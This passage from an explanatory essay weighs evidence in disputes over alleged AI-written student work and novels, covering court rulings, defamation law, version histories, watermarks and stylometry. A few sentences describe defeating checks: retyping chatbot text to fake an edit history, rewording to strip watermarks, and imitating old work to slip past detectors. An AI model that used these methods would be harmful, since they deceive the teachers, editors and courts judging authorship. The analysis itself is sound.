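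The hardest case is the student who denied any AI use, a law student in Maastricht. Her references contained wrong years, titles and page numbers. She said that she had relied on memory and incomplete notes, and that she has dyslexia. She handed over her old notes, but the judge could not find the errors there and decided that fraud was the best explanation, even without conclusive evidence. But errors that came from memory would not appear in her notes. The best available explanation can also leave reasonable doubt, so the judge seems to have required less proof than the standard the court set.

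A master's student in Dubai argued that detection software was unreliable. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that the Court of Cassation upheld the student's dismissal anyway, because an expert had found that the thesis cited nonexistent rulings. Doubts about the detector did not weaken that finding, which anyone with access to a law library could check.

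Many disputes end before a judge sees them. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F on appeal within the university. Students who do sue may have to give up their privacy. A University of Michigan student who received probation and an order to write a 1,000-word reflective essay argues that traits linked to her disabilities can look like AI. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) quotes a federal judge's refusal to let her sue under a pseudonym, so to contest the accusation in that court she has to attach her name to it and to her medical history.

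### What the law asks of a public accuser

Someone who accuses a writer of using AI in a post or an article is not bound by a university's rules, but can be sued for defamation, a false statement that damages a person's reputation. In the United States, the writer has to prove that the accuser was at fault. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains that a private person must show negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the accuser knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard would probably apply to a well-known novelist but not to a student, and it would be hard to meet against an accuser who sincerely trusted a detector.

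American law also protects pure opinion. *Minn. Supreme Court finds negative online comments were opinions*, from the press-freedom group RCFP, describes a doctor who lost a claim over online comments, including one that repeated a nurse's remark that the doctor was "a real tool". By the same reasoning, "this reads like a chatbot" is probably opinion, and "she had ChatGPT write chapter three" is a statement of fact. A post that says only "Pangram scored this 78%" falls in between. It is true if Pangram gave that score, no matter who wrote the book, but readers will take it as an accusation.

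Reports made in good faith to the right people have further protection, called qualified privilege. Reason (2025) gives the example of an employer's statements during a misconduct investigation. A professor who reports a suspicion to the integrity office has a better claim to that protection than one who posts it online. LCW's *Court Revives Defamation Claim Against Private School Principal for Making Disparaging Remarks* describes a principal who told students that a girl had been expelled for cheating. The trial court thought the privilege applied, but an appeal court revived her claim. The case didn't involve AI, but the same question about privilege would arise if a teacher named a suspected student in front of the class.

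Around the turn of 2025, Yang sued Neprash for defamation over an AI accusation. He says Neprash, a professor, altered the ChatGPT response. Some of Yang's lawsuits were still open in February 2026. Mia Ballard has also said she is pursuing legal action over *Shy Girl*.

In England, under the Defamation Act 2013, a writer who sues has to show serious harm to their reputation, and an accuser who relies on truth as a defense has to prove that the accusation is true. In the United States, a writer who sues over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the accusation is false. An American novelist would therefore need much the same evidence in a lawsuit as in a dispute with an agent.

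### Drafts and version histories

To prove they wrote a text, writers most often offer a record of how they wrote it. Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls version history the strongest evidence a writer can hold, and argues in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026) that nobody can manufacture three weeks of edits after being accused. This holds when the company that hosts the document sets the timestamps, but less reliably for files on a person's own computer, where the owner can change the clock.

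A dishonest writer can also prepare by retyping a chatbot's text slowly, with pauses and corrections, so that the version history shows typing instead of one large paste. Detailed drafts are harder to fake convincingly. It would take a forger a great deal of work to fake the drafts of a novel that changed its narrator in the third draft, with the abandoned chapters still in the file. Drafts from before June 2020, when the first outsiders got access to GPT-3, nearly rule out its use.

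Missing drafts are a different matter, because their weight depends on how many honest writers keep them. The table uses invented figures and starts from even odds that a machine wrote the text:

| Situation | Honest writers with a full history | Machine users who can produce one | Chance of machine text if the history exists | Chance if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student told in advance to keep one | 90% | 20% | 18% | 89% |
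| Novelist in 2021, with no such rule | 30% | 5% | 14% | 58% |

Good drafts help a student and a novelist about equally in showing that they wrote a text. Missing drafts count heavily against a student who knew the rule to keep them, but barely at all against a novelist who had no reason to keep old files. An editor who treats the two alike is unfair to the novelist, who had no such rule to follow.

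The burden of keeping records falls almost entirely on honest writers. Grammarly developed a tool that records whether a student typed a passage, pasted it or had a model write it, and its head of education called this "almost like your insurance policy". Turnitin was working on a similar tool in 2024. For people who use AI openly, Illingworth recommends a log of the date, the tool, the request, and what the writer kept or refused. Such a log can support an account like that of the Groningen student, who could show which part ChatGPT had been used on. But a log is easy to write afterwards, unless it is kept in a document with its own version history.

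Drafts also help only if somebody takes the time to read them, and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent decided within a day.

### Talking to the writer

An interview can test whether a person knows their own text. Someone who wrote a story can usually explain why a character disappeared halfway through or what they cut, and someone who wrote an essay should know what its main source argues. A person who pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it will struggle to answer such questions.

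A dishonest writer can study the text before an interview about it, and an honest one can do badly because of nerves, a disability or the time that has passed since writing it. An interview is also a better test of whether someone understands the ideas than of whether they wrote the sentences. A student who planned an essay and had a model write it up would probably answer every question well.

Contradictions in an interview can count heavily against a writer, as they did against Yang, so it matters that both sides agree on what the writer said. In the Adelphi case, they disagreed. The professor's report says Newby denied using AI but admitted using Grammarly. Newby's petition says the professor asked whether he had used Grammarly, described as a generative AI program, and he denied it. Both accounts could be honest, because Grammarly both corrects spelling and rewrites whole essays, which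 could have confused the conversation. An interviewer can avoid this by asking which functions the student used and giving the student a written record to correct.

### Invented sources and leftover phrases

Some signs of machine writing are visible to anyone. A reference to a book that does not exist, or a sentence in which a chatbot offers further help, is much better evidence than a suspicious style. A person may misremember a year or a page number, but will rarely invent an author, a title and a journal that fit together.

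Even then, the trace only shows that a model handled that passage. The Groningen student had compiled his list of sources himself, and the invented ones came from software that tidied it. A student can also copy a false reference from another student's paper without checking it.

The accuser is responsible for checking the references. Looking up a dozen takes less than an hour, and the Dutch judge thought the university should have done it. Both sides can then verify the result, which they can't do with a detector's score.

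The absence of leftover chatbot phrases or invented sources proves very little about who wrote a text. A careful user can easily delete a stray phrase, and current chatbots can search the web for real sources. Fiction has no bibliography to check. The original GPT-3 continued a text in the style of the prompt rather than acting as an assistant, so a story generated with it in 2021 is unlikely to end with the polite offers of further help that gave away later users.

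### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's owner builds into the text it generates. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly raises the probability of every token in one half. The favored half changes from token to token, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count how many tokens come from the favored halves.

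If a watermark favors half of the vocabulary, a person's 200-token text will contain about 100 favored tokens by chance, give or take seven. If the watermark raises that share to 70% in a model's text, the count will be about 140. Fewer than one in ten million texts by people would reach 140 by chance. The tester can calculate this error rate in advance, and unlike an ordinary detector's error rate, it hardly depends on whether the author writes plainly or is still learning English.

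Watermarks still have serious gaps:

- They exist only if the company that runs the model adds them. People who run a model on their own computer can leave them out.
- A second model that rewords the text replaces most of the tokens and much of the pattern.
- A person who asked a watermarked model to polish their own essay would carry the mark as well.
- Formulas, lists and standard phrases leave little choice of words in which to hide a pattern.

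GPT-3-class text carried no watermark. OpenAI's service drew tokens according to the model's probabilities and the user's settings, without a watermarking key. In 2024 the company said it was holding back a detection tool, partly out of concern for groups such as people writing in a second language. Nobody can add a watermark to text that already exists, so the absence of one from a story written between 2020 and 2023 is no evidence that a person wrote it.

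### Comparison with earlier writing

Teachers often say they know a student's writing, and Yang's graders compared his exam with his previous work. Such a comparison can show that the writing changed but not why, because people write differently after a good course, with an editor, or under time pressure. An eight-hour exam and a term paper would differ even if the same person wrote both unaided.

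Comparing a disputed text with the person's earlier writing is more reliable when the earlier texts are of the same kind and date from before late 2022. It is more reliable still when the judges don't know which text is under suspicion. A department could give a grader the disputed answer and old exams by five students, without names, and ask which student wrote it. If the grader can't pick out the accused student's undisputed earlier work, the grader's sense that the new text "doesn't sound like" that student is weak evidence.

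A dishonest writer can ask a model to imitate their old work. This kind of imitation made all three detectors in Epoch AI's test miss more machine text. In universities, the accuser usually has the earlier writing already, but in publishing the writer has to supply it, and a debut novelist may have nothing comparable.

Frontier models can now identify some writers from a single text. Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, but only 20% of those by writers it rated as moderately familiar.

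If a model identifies the accused novelist as the author of an unpublished chapter, that supports the novelist's claim that the style is theirs. It doesn't rule out machine help, because a model's rewriting only partly hides an author's identity, and someone could have asked a chatbot to imitate the novelist.

The method depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training, so people who have published little can't use it to clear their names. Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Jerry Falade and O'Connor Mertens both came under suspicion over debut novels, and Olmsted and Newby over college assignments. A model's failure to recognize their writing is not evidence against them.
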